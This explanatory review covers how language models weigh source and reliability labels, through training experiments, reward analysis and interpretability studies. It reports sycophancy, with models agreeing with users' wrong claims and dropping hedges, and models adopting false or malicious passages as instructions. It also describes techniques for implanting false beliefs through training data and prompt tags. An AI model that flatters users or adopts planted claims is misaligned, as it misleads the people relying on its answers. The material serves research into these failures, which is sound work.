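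One instruction did prevent the model from learning the false claims. The researchers trained it on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with the full false story, a statement that the story was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they later removed this opening, the model no longer answered as if the story were true.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A simpler possibility is that the model could predict the replies by copying from the story in its context, which left little to learn. Copying is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. The longer disclaimer also summarized the false story, yet the model still came to believe the plausible claims. A similar instruction to pretend, placed at the top of documents instead of conversations, also worked only partly.

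### Learning from a document and reading it in a prompt

These experiments test what models learn from labelled text during training, whereas in retrieval-augmented generation the model reads the text in its prompt. Training changes the model's parameters, but the warning is no longer visible when someone asks a question later, so the model may have learned the claim without learning to connect it with the warning. Retrieval leaves the parameters unchanged, and the warning is still visible when the model answers. A model could therefore fail to discount false documents during training and still discount a retrieved passage properly.

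Training and prompting also had different effects in *Believe It or Not*. The researchers tried to implant the same false claims with a prompt, using the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The prompted Llama used the claims in practical tasks and indirect reasoning much as the trained version did, but it often abandoned them when challenged, while the trained version usually defended them.

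The disclaimer results therefore can't show how much a model will discount a retrieved passage with a warning. They do show that next-token training on text marked false did not, by itself, teach the model to treat the text as false. If pretraining works the same way, it gives a model little practice at weighting a claim by its label. This inference is uncertain, because Slocum and colleagues trained a finished chat model on a narrow set of documents, which is very different from pretraining a new one.

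### Tags that predict which definitions are right

If labels have little effect because they predict little, training that makes them predictive should increase their effect. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with tags made of random characters, which had no meaning before training.

"Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources" gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on definitions and on questions with answers. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Definitions with one tag were always consistent with the questions, so if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". With the other tag, the answers never fit the person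 named. The model could so predict answers better by using definitions with the first tag and ignoring those with the second.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using the same two tags but no questions. When they then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the other tag. The tags were random, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text.

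The effect also depended on how reliable the tags were. When each tag was equally likely to come with a consistent or an inconsistent definition, the model treated the tags alike. As the tags became more predictive, the difference in how the model treated them grew. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition agreed with the questions and answers it had seen. Next-token training can therefore teach a model something like the ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

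The effect was small, though, and the data were artificial. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and it largely disappeared when the definition put the name before the alias. Oddly, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. In the first stage, the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one, although training on all the data at once made the reliable tag the most effective.

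Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that after the first stage, learning a reliable definition changes the model in a way that is more like learning the matching answers. They found some support for this by comparing gradients, the directions in which each example would push the model's parameters. The gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were more similar to those for their questions, even before the model had trained on those definitions. They say they don't know what causes this similarity.

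Even familiar words had a limited effect on learning. In another test, the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as tags. When asked who an alias referred to, the model named the defined person more often after "is" than after "is not". But when asked about that person's attributes, such as country, its answers showed no such difference.

Slocum and colleagues' result about credible institutions and the implicit meta-learning result both fit the next-token argument, though they may seem to conflict. In the tag experiment, the model had only one short definition to learn from, whereas Slocum and colleagues repeated each claim across thousands of documents. The tag was also never wrong, which made it a much more consistent guide to the truth than a real institution's name. Neither result shows how much models learned about real sources from ordinary web pages.

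### Source addresses in pretraining

Several experiments in 2025 added source information back to pretraining text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* placed each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and used ordinary text for the last 10%. The final stage was necessary because models trained only on text with domain names did worse when the names were missing. This dependence shows that next-token training can teach a model to use a source's name when the name is always present.

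Web addresses can also make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test performance a standard model reached after 100 billion, when each test prompt included five worked examples. The addresses made the text easier to predict from the start of training. Scores for a page's educational quality and labels for its topic and format did not noticeably speed up training.

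This result may come from how much detail the label contains, though it looks like the expected advantage of names over numbers. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores sped up training, while coarse labels didn't. Fine-grained scores may help partly by giving the model information about the topic. Combining the score with the URL brought no further gain, and the model didn't seem to use either consistently.

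Supplying labels during training may also weaken a model's ability to infer information from the text itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages whose hidden rules the researchers knew. Adding labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden rules from a small amount of text. This supports the idea that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to infer the kind of source from the text.

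These results don't show that a model gives more weight to a good source than a bad one, because the experiments measured how quickly models learned and how well they did on tests. A web address could improve both by indicating a page's topic and style, without making the model any less likely to rely on false claims.

### A tag that makes models believe what follows

In the experiment closest to retrieval, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on labelled documents and then put a new claim under the same label in the prompt. Their goal in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* was a single model that would believe any statement inside a special "facts" tag. They created about 10,000 false facts and had a model write 200 to 500 documents for each, all assuming the fact was true. They then trained Qwen3 8B to predict each document, with its fact in the tag before the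 document.

Here the tag is highly predictive, because the tagged fact indicates what the document will claim. If next-token training teaches a model to use labels that help predict the text, the model should learn to rely on the tag even for facts it has never seen. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by measuring a *belief rate*, the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

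When the original model's answer agreed with a provided fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from, which counted as a failure, so its low rate doesn't mean that it ignored the facts. Much of the increase may therefore come from the model dropping "the provided facts state that..." and stating the claim as its own knowledge. The experiment was meant to produce this change, but when an answer is based on an unreliable passage, readers want to know where the claim came from.

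The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. The belief rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets. When a user objected to a tagged fact, the model was also more likely to give it up than a version trained on documents about that one fact. The model had the most trouble with claims about events after its knowledge cutoff. It had no knowledge of its own about those events, so it tended to attribute the claims to the prompt.

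Sutradhar and Roger show that training on labelled text can greatly change what a model does with a new passage in the prompt, which the disclaimer experiments do not show. But the tag always came before documents that agreed with it, so nothing in the training would teach the model different degrees of trust. To teach the difference between 55% and 95%, the training text would have to agree with claims labelled 55% about 55% of the time and with claims labelled 95% about 95% of the time.

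### Knowledge of sources and practice at using it

Models can often identify the better source when asked, so missing knowledge can't be the whole cause of their failure to use labels. The next-token argument is consistent with this. Pretraining text contains many direct statements about sources, such as that The Onion is satirical, and predicting them teaches a model to describe or rate a source. To learn to use the rating, a model needs text in which a claim attributed to The Onion comes before evidence that the claim is false, and such text could be rare.

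The experiments support this distinction. Llama recognized the disclaimers on its training documents but learned most of the claims anyway. The random tags, by contrast, carried no prior knowledge about sources but gained influence once they predicted which definitions were right. Llama had lacked practice at using the label.

Telling a model to use its knowledge isn't always enough to make up for this. Ahdritz and Kleiman instructed models to leave less trustworthy sources out of their summaries. When the less trustworthy source was a Reddit post, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 still included information from the post in 57% to 87% of summaries, depending on the model and which reliable source was used.

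Written reasoning helps when two sources contradict each other, which also fits the argument. Once a model has written "this source is usually wrong, so", it can draw on many training examples of what people write next.

The names of news outlets appear often in pretraining text, yet in Learn2Discern they had almost no effect on how far models moved. This may be because an outlet's name mostly predicts the subject and style of an article, and only rarely whether its claims are true. That explanation fits the next-token argument, but it was made after the fact. The result also shows that familiarity alone is a poor guide to which labels will work.

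Differences between finished models are even harder to explain with this argument. Gemma 4 31B responded strongly to a source's stated accuracy, while Qwen3-32B didn't respond at all, though they are similar in size and both learned to predict text before their developers tuned them further. Their pretraining data may have differed in a relevant way, but later training with rewards is at least as likely to have caused the difference.

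## Rewards for using what the prompt supplies

After pretraining, developers use *post-training* to turn the model from a text predictor into an assistant. They usually begin with *instruction tuning*, which trains the model to imitate sample replies, and then reward it for replies that people prefer or that a program can check. If using the supplied passage earns a good score in nearly every example, the model will learn to use passages, but training will give it no incentive to use their confidence and source labels.

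### Passages that are always right

SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage and takes the correct answer from that passage, so the passage always counts as right. Suppose each passage also had a label $L$, and let $c(L)$ be the share of passages with that label whose answer counts as correct. A model can improve its score by using the label only if $c(L)$ differs between labels. In SQuAD, $c(L)$ would be 1 for every label, so copying from a passage marked 5% confident would score as well as copying from one marked 95%.

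Some training data labels the passage's answer as correct even when it is false. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a model on passages that contradict what it knows, so that it learns to "trust retrieved evidence" instead of relying only on memory. This makes sense when a user pastes in a new price list and wants answers based on it. But it also rewards the model for adopting false claims, regardless of their source.

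Neither example shows how much data of this kind went into current models, and developers mostly keep their post-training data private. Such data may be a small share of what is public. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction-tuning datasets and found that few instructions in any of them depended on text supplied earlier in the conversation. It also found that tuned models became worse at extracting information from a user's text when the prompt used the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's. The paper attributes this to a learned tendency to give the user's words less weight.

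### Instruction tuning can weaken reliance on passages

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that models' reliance on supplied passages rose and then fell during instruction tuning. If tuning simply taught models to copy, that reliance should have kept rising. The researchers tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) on three public datasets, and tested them during training with text that contradicted what the models had already learned. The tests included altered biographies of 500 real people, passages about invented world events, and instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word.

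In Llama 2, the share of answers that followed the supplied text rose from 30% to 60% early in one training run, then fell to around 35%. With the passages about world events, the share rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on ordinary tests, including SQuAD, kept improving long after the decline began.

Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to examples in which the passage agrees with what the model already knows. A model asked which instrument Emmy played needs the passage that mentions Emmy's love of playing the violin, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from memory. Early in training, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's, so these have the most influence and teach it to rely on the passage. Once it answers them well, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model reduces its remaining error by relying more on memory. The decline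 still occurred when the researchers kept only examples with supplied text, and when the prompt told the model to prioritise that text.

Instruction tuning can therefore raise or lower a model's general reliance on passages. But the passages about Emmy and Einstein are both correct, so neither example would teach a model to treat good and bad sources differently. These experiments also trained small models, now several years old, by imitation, so they don't show what training with rewards would do.

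### A reward that ignores the source

Guo and colleagues work out what would happen if training rewarded a model for choosing whatever answer a hint suggested. Developers commonly combine such rewards with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\sum_j \pi(j)\log\frac{\pi(j)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(j)}.$$

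Here $\pi(j)$ is the trained model's probability for answer $j$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}(j)$ is the original model's. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that the original rarely gave.

Let the reward for the hinted answer be $R$ and the weight of the penalty be $\beta$. For a prompt that includes the hint, let $p$ be the original model's probability for the hinted answer and $x$ the trained model's. Changing the proportions among the other answers would increase the penalty without earning any reward, so the best solution leaves them alone. Training then has to maximize

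$$Rx-\beta\left[x\log\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{R}{\beta}.$$

The reward adds $R/\beta$ to the log-odds of the hinted answer regardless of the source. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.6$, it adds 1.67, which multiplies the odds by 5.3. In the branch-line example, if the model gave 1959 a probability of 10% after reading an uninformative passage, this training would raise that probability to 37%, provided that the model's answers without the passage stayed the same.

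Rewarding correct answers would have the same effect if every passage in the training data were right. The result changes if the labels are informative. Suppose that passages labelled $c$ are right with probability $c$, that their errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, and that the model has no other way to tell which answer is right. The average reward is then $Rc$ for the passage's answer and $R(1-c)/3$ for each of the others, so training adds

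$$\frac{R}{\beta}\left(c-\frac{1-c}{3}\right)$$

to the log-odds of the passage's answer. With the same $R$ and $\beta$, this is 1.56 for a 95% label, 0.67 for a 55% label and zero for a 25% label. Rewards can therefore teach a model to use labels, but only if the training data includes passages that are wrong about as often as their labels imply.

### From the reward to the measured shift

The $R/\beta$ term compares the model before and after training on the same hinted prompt. Experiments on finished models instead compare prompts with and without a hint. Guo and colleagues connect the two by splitting the measured log-odds shift into three parts:

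$$\Delta=A+B-C.$$

$A$, the initial response, is how far the hint moved the model before the reward training. $B$, the training update, is how much training changed the log-odds on the hinted prompt, which equals $R/\beta$ if training reaches the optimum. $C$, the drift, is how much training changed the log-odds on the same question without a hint. Drift can occur even if training never includes unhinted prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for both. If an uninformative hint initially had no effect, and training raised the log-odds by 1.67 with the hint and 0.40 without it, the measured shift would be $0 + 1.67 - 0.40 = 1.27$.

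A uniform reward could explain why a model leans toward a useless source, but not why the label has so little effect. In this formula, $B$ is the same for every source at the optimum, and $C$ is always the same because it concerns a prompt without a source. Training therefore leaves the difference between a 5% source and a 95% source unchanged. If the original model had followed the Bayesian benchmark, the difference would still match it after training, but in Qwen and Gemma the difference was far smaller.

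The labels may have had little effect even before the reward training, as the argument about next-token prediction implies. Training that stops before the optimum could also narrow the difference between how often the model gives a reliable source's answer and an unreliable source's. A reward barely changes an answer that the model already gives nearly every time, so the reliable source's answer would gain less.

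### A source that carried no information

Guo and colleagues tested the reward account on a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), where they could measure all three parts exactly. They created 800 artificial questions, each identified by an eight-digit string and based on a random four-step process that ended in one of four answers. A hint named an answer and one of two sources.

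They first trained the model to answer with the correct probabilities, both with and without hints. The weak source picked its answer at random, so its hints had no effect on the correct probabilities. The strong source was right about 47.5% of the time, which justifies a shift of 1 in log-odds. They then used only prompts with hints and rewarded the model equally for following either source, with $R=1$ and $\beta=0.6$.

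After 5,000 updates, hints from the weak source shifted answers substantially, even though they still carried no information. Hints from the strong source still had a larger effect. The average shift was about the same whether the hinted answer had started out likely or unlikely, as in the real language models.

Drift accounted for another similarity to the real models, in which questions susceptible to one source were usually susceptible to the others. The small model's responses to its two sources correlated at about 0.80 across questions and hinted answers, and this fell to 0.32 when the researchers removed the effect of drift. Both figures cover only answers with a final unhinted probability between 10% and 90%. When the researchers included every answer, even those that the random process could never produce, removing drift raised the correlation instead.

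Guo and colleagues chose the 5,000-update point because its curves resembled those of the real models, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. The exponential tilt fits the small model well, but a Bayesian update can take the same form, so a good fit can't show that rewards are the cause. Guo and colleagues say their experiment doesn't establish why the language models follow hints. They lacked the training details and intermediate versions of those models needed to measure $A$, $B$ and $C$.

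### What human raters reward

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the prompt, RLHF could reward the language model for following any hint, even though developers don't normally intend this.

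In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how reward training affects *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. They show that a small amount of reward training increases sycophancy if agreeing replies get a higher reward than corrections, averaged across prompts. Under stronger training, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average. The training has almost no effect when the original model nearly always gives the same kind of reply.

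Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement with the user. They added a wrong suggestion from the user, or an objection such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the prompts.

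They also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies received higher rewards and fell on the others. The model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

RLHF therefore doesn't uniformly reward following hints, since corrections scored higher on most prompts. The experiments also concern a user's opinion. A tendency to please the user doesn't easily explain why a model would follow a retrieved passage, or why the models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* adopted a tool's wrong numbers more often than the user's. Raters could still reward the use of passages, because a rater who doesn't know the answer may check the reply against the passage in the prompt, and a copied error would then look correct.

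### Raters and hedged answers

Rewards can also affect how firmly a model states an answer. Given a passage labelled 55% confidence, a model that has learned to avoid hedging would have to state one of the years as fact or abstain.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the chat models of 2023 rarely expressed uncertainty unless asked. They tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on exam questions from MMLU. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. When prompted to include one, the models expressed certainty more often than uncertainty, and their confident answers were right only 53% of the time.

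In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models used more hedges than confident expressions before RLHF, and the reverse afterwards. Zhou and colleagues then used a public reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers that expressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged answers averaged −1.86.

The human preferences behind that reward model were much less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the replies that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters seem to have disliked hedging, but they didn't favor confident expressions over plain statements. Accuracy could explain part of the difference. Hedged answers in the MMLU test were right only 32% of the time, so raters who preferred correct answers would have rejected more hedged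 ones even if they didn't mind hedging.

A preference for plain statements is enough to hide uncertainty. In another experiment, people playing a trivia game relied on plainly stated answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on answers beginning with phrases like "I'm certain". Readers are therefore likely to take a statement as confident when a model leaves out its hedge.

Most newer evidence is about what models write rather than how people rate it. The models that Belem and colleagues tested strengthened hedged claims, possibly because raters dislike hedging, but pretraining on confident prose could also explain it.

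### The supplied passage as a request

A model might also use a poor passage because it treats the passage's presence as a request to use it. People seldom supply a document with a question unless they think the document will help, so a cooperative listener has some reason to work from it. Linguists use the term *accommodation* for going along with something the speaker takes for granted. The opposing habit is *epistemic vigilance*, or checking whether the speaker or source deserves belief.

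Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) use accommodation and vigilance to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Guo and colleagues cite this work as showing that cues about reliability affect whether models challenge such beliefs. If so, accommodation doesn't completely eliminate vigilance.

A question can also assume a false claim even when the prompt contains no passage. For example, "Why did the branch line close in 1959?" assumes the date. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that presenting information as given is an effective way to embed false claims. On *Cancer-Myth*, a set of 585 questions about cancer with false assumptions, models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet corrected the assumption at most 43% of the time. Cautionary prompts raised this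 to 80%, but the models then also claimed to find false assumptions in 41% of questions that had none. The prompts seem to have made the models both better at catching false claims and more suspicious in general.

The request account explains the weak effect of labels better than a uniform reward does. If the model takes its task to be answering from the passage, a low reliability figure doesn't change that task. This fits a line in Qwen's reasoning about a malicious actor's suggestion, "It is an instruction to me." It also fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that, on some logic problems, models adopted solutions they had rejected when checking them.

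*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the instruction changed how closely models followed a passage. It also warns that different instructions change the format of replies, so comparisons can be misleading if the scoring program handles some formats better than others.

If a model uses an excerpt only because it interprets the prompt as a request to do so, it should stop when the user says not to rely on the excerpt. In Guo and colleagues' test, that instruction removed only about half of the excerpt's effect on the log-odds. Misreading the request may therefore explain part of the effect, but some of it remains when the request is clear.

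### Comparing models before and after post-training

In the largest comparison so far, post-training did not always make models easier to sway. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including base models (before post-training) and instruction-tuned versions. It used two-option questions on which the model initially favored the correct answer, then added a suggestion that the other answer was right.

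De Marez and colleagues measure how strongly a model favors the correct answer $a$ over the wrong answer $b$ as

$$S=\log P(a)-\log P(b).$$

The model switches when the suggestion reduces $S$ by more than the initial value of $S$. A low switching rate can therefore mean that the model had high confidence in its first answer or that the suggestion had little effect.

Models switched answers 55% of the time when the suggestion came from an expert and 46% of the time when it came from a random person. When the user suggested the wrong answer, models switched 17% of the time if the user was "very unsure" and 47% if "very sure". The kinds of suggestion ranked in broadly the same order of strength in 52 of the 56 models. Post-training alone can't explain this order, because the 56 include base models from all six families tested.

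Instruction tuning mostly made models more sure of the correct answer at the start. Larger tuned models were less affected by suggestions than smaller ones, while larger base models were slightly more affected. Some small models switched more often after tuning. The reward account could therefore still apply to Guo and colleagues' models, which are all small, but these results make it less convincing as a general explanation.

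De Marez and colleagues didn't vary a source's stated accuracy. To separate the accounts, researchers could run Guo and colleagues' test from 0% to 100% on one model before and after post-training, with and without the suggestion. They would also need a version in which the prompt explains that the passage is there by accident. The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Before post-training | After post-training |
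| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining gives little practice with labels | A 5% source and a 95% source have similar effects | The difference between them stays small |
| Post-training rewards the use of any passage | An uninformative source has little effect | Every source gains about the same extra effect |
| Post-training teaches the model to treat a passage as a request | Explaining that the passage is there by accident changes little | The same explanation removes most of the passage's effect |

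More than one account could be right. For example, a base model might respond weakly to labels, and post-training might then add the same extra pull towards every source. A model could also learn from conversations in its pretraining text to treat passages as requests, in which case the accidental passage would already have less effect before post-training.

OLMo 2, an open model family, suits this test because its developers released versions from before post-training, after imitation training, after preference training, and at the end. Researchers should test the later versions with and without the chat template, since the template can change how well a model uses supplied text. They should also compare log-odds shifts instead of switching rates. Otherwise, a model that became more sure of its own answers would appear to have become better at judging sources.

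## How a passage and its label are held inside the model

To use a label, a model has to do three things. It has to tie "right 95% of the time" to the claim about 1959 and not to some other passage, a step researchers call *binding*. It has to turn the figure into a strength, such as the log-odds shift in the Bayesian benchmark. Then it has to scale the influence of "1959" on the answer by that strength. If any step fails, the answer will be nearly the same under a 95% label and a 55% label.

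Researchers study such steps through the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at every layer. They can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read a property of the prompt from a hidden state. If the probe works, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the computation and see whether the answer changes.

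### Copying an answer without its label

Information moves between tokens through *attention*. At the position where the model is about to answer, each attention head computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ for every token so far. The better the match, the more of that token's value vector $v_j$ goes into the head's output:

$$o=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}.$$

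Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the attention weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. In a head that copies, the value vector from "1959" raises the score of 1959 as the next token.

Suppose a copying head adds 4.04 to this score when all its attention is on "1959". Adding to one option's score raises its log-odds by the same amount, so this would be the right shift for a 95% source. For a 55% source the shift should be 1.30, so the attention on "1959" would have to fall to about a third. Copying doesn't guarantee that drop, because a head that matches a year in a sentence about the last train will match the same year under either label.

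This kind of copying would add the same amount to the log-odds for every source, much as Gemma 4 E2B did in the accuracy test by Guo and colleagues. But that model reasoned before it answered, so a single copying step can't fully explain the result.

The position of the label may also matter, because in standard language models a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token. If the label comes before the passage, the hidden state for "1959" can contain information about the source's reliability. If the label comes afterwards, the model can combine the date with the label only at a later position.

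*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reviews the history of copying heads. *Induction heads*, described in 2022, find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. *Name-mover heads*, described in 2023, copy a name that other heads have helped to select. In both cases, choosing where to copy from is a separate step from transferring the content. A label could affect the choice, but the transfer can work without it.

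In 2023, Yu and colleagues observed that some attention heads promote the answer in the prompt and others promote the memorized one. *Memory vs. Context?* points out that this division hasn't generalized well. Later work on the ParaConflict benchmark found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effect of altering several heads together isn't always the sum of their individual effects.

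Some interventions change how much a model relies on its prompt rather than its prior knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that Jin and colleagues (2024) did this by removing selected attention heads. Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between the two sources and found a single direction in one layer that controlled the choice. These results are causal evidence about reliance on the prompt in general, but adjusting such a direction could increase a model's reliance on fan fiction as much as on an encyclopedia.

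The heads that suppress copying don't seem to distinguish true statements from false ones either. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) tested whether certain heads suppress only false statements, and found that they also suppress true ones in the prompt. The model can also lose a passage's answer after finding it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes how copying heads can fail to retain the answer and how feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, can overwrite it with memorized knowledge.

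### Tracing a source's reputation

A source's name can have a large effect inside a model when the question is about the source. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of news articles and changed only the outlet's name at the top. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" ranged from 6.32 for the New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer. The model's ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings.

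To find where this judgment forms, Liao and Cao used *activation patching*. They copied the hidden state at the last token of an article headed "Daily Mail" into the model's run on the same article headed "National Enquirer". Patching in the first 60% of the layers hardly changed the answer. Patching at layer 19 transferred 37% of the difference between the two outlets, and patching in the late layers transferred nearly all of it. In a second model, InternVL3-8B, the effect began at almost the same relative depth.

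A probe separated the reputable outlets from the others perfectly at every layer, including layer 1, where patching had no effect. It had probably learned to recognize the names, so its accuracy didn't show that the model had formed a judgment about the outlets.

The patching result is causal evidence about how a model judges a source, but not about how it uses that judgment to answer another question. Liao and Cao conclude that the outlet's identity overrides the article's content, but their question was about the outlet, so its name should have counted heavily. A comparable test on the branch-line question would copy the hidden states for "1959" from the prompt with the 95% label into the one with the 55% label. If the answer changed, the model must have attached information about reliability to the claim itself.

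A model can also judge a claim correctly in one prompt and fail to use that judgment in another. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models with a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When asked to review that claim alone, the models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But when they had to produce an estimate from the whole thread, adding the impossible statistics to a plausible description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did.

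Pradhan and Goley trained probes on two of the 32-billion-parameter models and tested them on unseen subjects. When a claim appeared alone, the probes separated valid from impossible statistics with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the thread, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. A probe for whether the method sounded appropriate still reached 0.83 and 0.92. Experiments that corrupted the description of the method indicated that the models use this signal.

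The loss of the signal is weaker evidence than the model's behavior. The probes read only the last token of the prompt and looked for a pattern shared between subjects, so the information could have survived elsewhere or in another form. The model may also never have checked the statistics, because the thread didn't ask for a review.

Binding is probably not the main obstacle in simple prompts. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99% to 100% of the time, which required attaching each record to the right source. Yet swapping the records changed their choices by only 0 to 4 percentage points. The swap had much larger effects on some other models that recognized the better source about as well, so the weak step must come after recognition, and it is weaker in some models than in others.

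### What a retrieved document changes

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) compares the hidden states of three models when given a relevant document, a distracting one on a similar subject, or a random one. Yeh and Li plotted the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which determines the first word of the answer, in the two dimensions that captured the most variation.

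Random documents moved the hidden state furthest from its position without a document, and the models usually then abstained. Given a random document, Gemma 3 27B abstained on 97.6% of the trivia questions it could answer without one. The version without instruction tuning still answered 89.4% of its own easy questions correctly, and its hidden states hardly moved. Both the movement and the abstentions therefore seem to come largely from post-training.

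Relevant documents left the hidden state close to its position without a document, especially in the later layers. Yeh and Li interpret this as the model's existing knowledge reducing the document's influence. But when given a relevant document, Gemma correctly answered 65% of the questions it had previously got wrong. A small movement in the plot can therefore accompany a change from a wrong answer to a correct one. The large movements may mostly reflect whether the model is about to answer or abstain.

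The evidence about distracting documents is more relevant to labels. In Llama 4, the hidden states for random documents became distinct after about layer 23, while those for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. If the model represents a misleading passage much as it represents a useful one, later layers have little basis for treating them differently. This evidence is correlational because Yeh and Li didn't alter the hidden states. They also varied the documents' relevance, not their stated sources.

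Incorrect passages can also mislead a model even when its internal activity differs measurably between correct and incorrect ones. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) calculated a score from how closely the model's internal representations of the output and the passage matched, and how much the feed-forward layers contributed. This score distinguished correct from incorrect passages better than the model's own stated confidence did. Incorrect passages still lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 71% to 36%. The score may partly detect whether a passage agrees with what the model already knows, which would make it less useful on unfamiliar subjects.

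### Whether an answer came from the passage

If a passage's source is unreliable, the model should discount an answer it took from the passage, but not one it already had good reason to give. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried to tell these cases apart. They use "provenance" to mean whether a claim came from the passage or from the model's memory, not who wrote or published the passage.

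The researchers replaced a value in the passages, such as a year, with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the original claim as coming from the passage if the model now gave the false value, and as memorized if it repeated the original value. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims were memorized, depending on the model. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the memorized claims still carried a citation to a passage.

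Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to identify memorized claims without editing the passages. They measured the probability the model gave to the disputed value and how widely it spread probability over alternatives. Without the passages in the prompt, these measures ranked memorized claims above the others with scores of 0.61 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. With the passages present, the scores in five of the six models were between 0.46 and 0.58, indistinguishable from chance. The sixth model had only six memorized claims.

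They attribute this to the passage's effect on the model's confidence. If the model learned in training that the line closed in 1959, it is already confident of the year, and if it didn't, the passage makes it confident. Once the passage is in the prompt, the model's confidence therefore no longer indicates whether the year came from training or from the passage.

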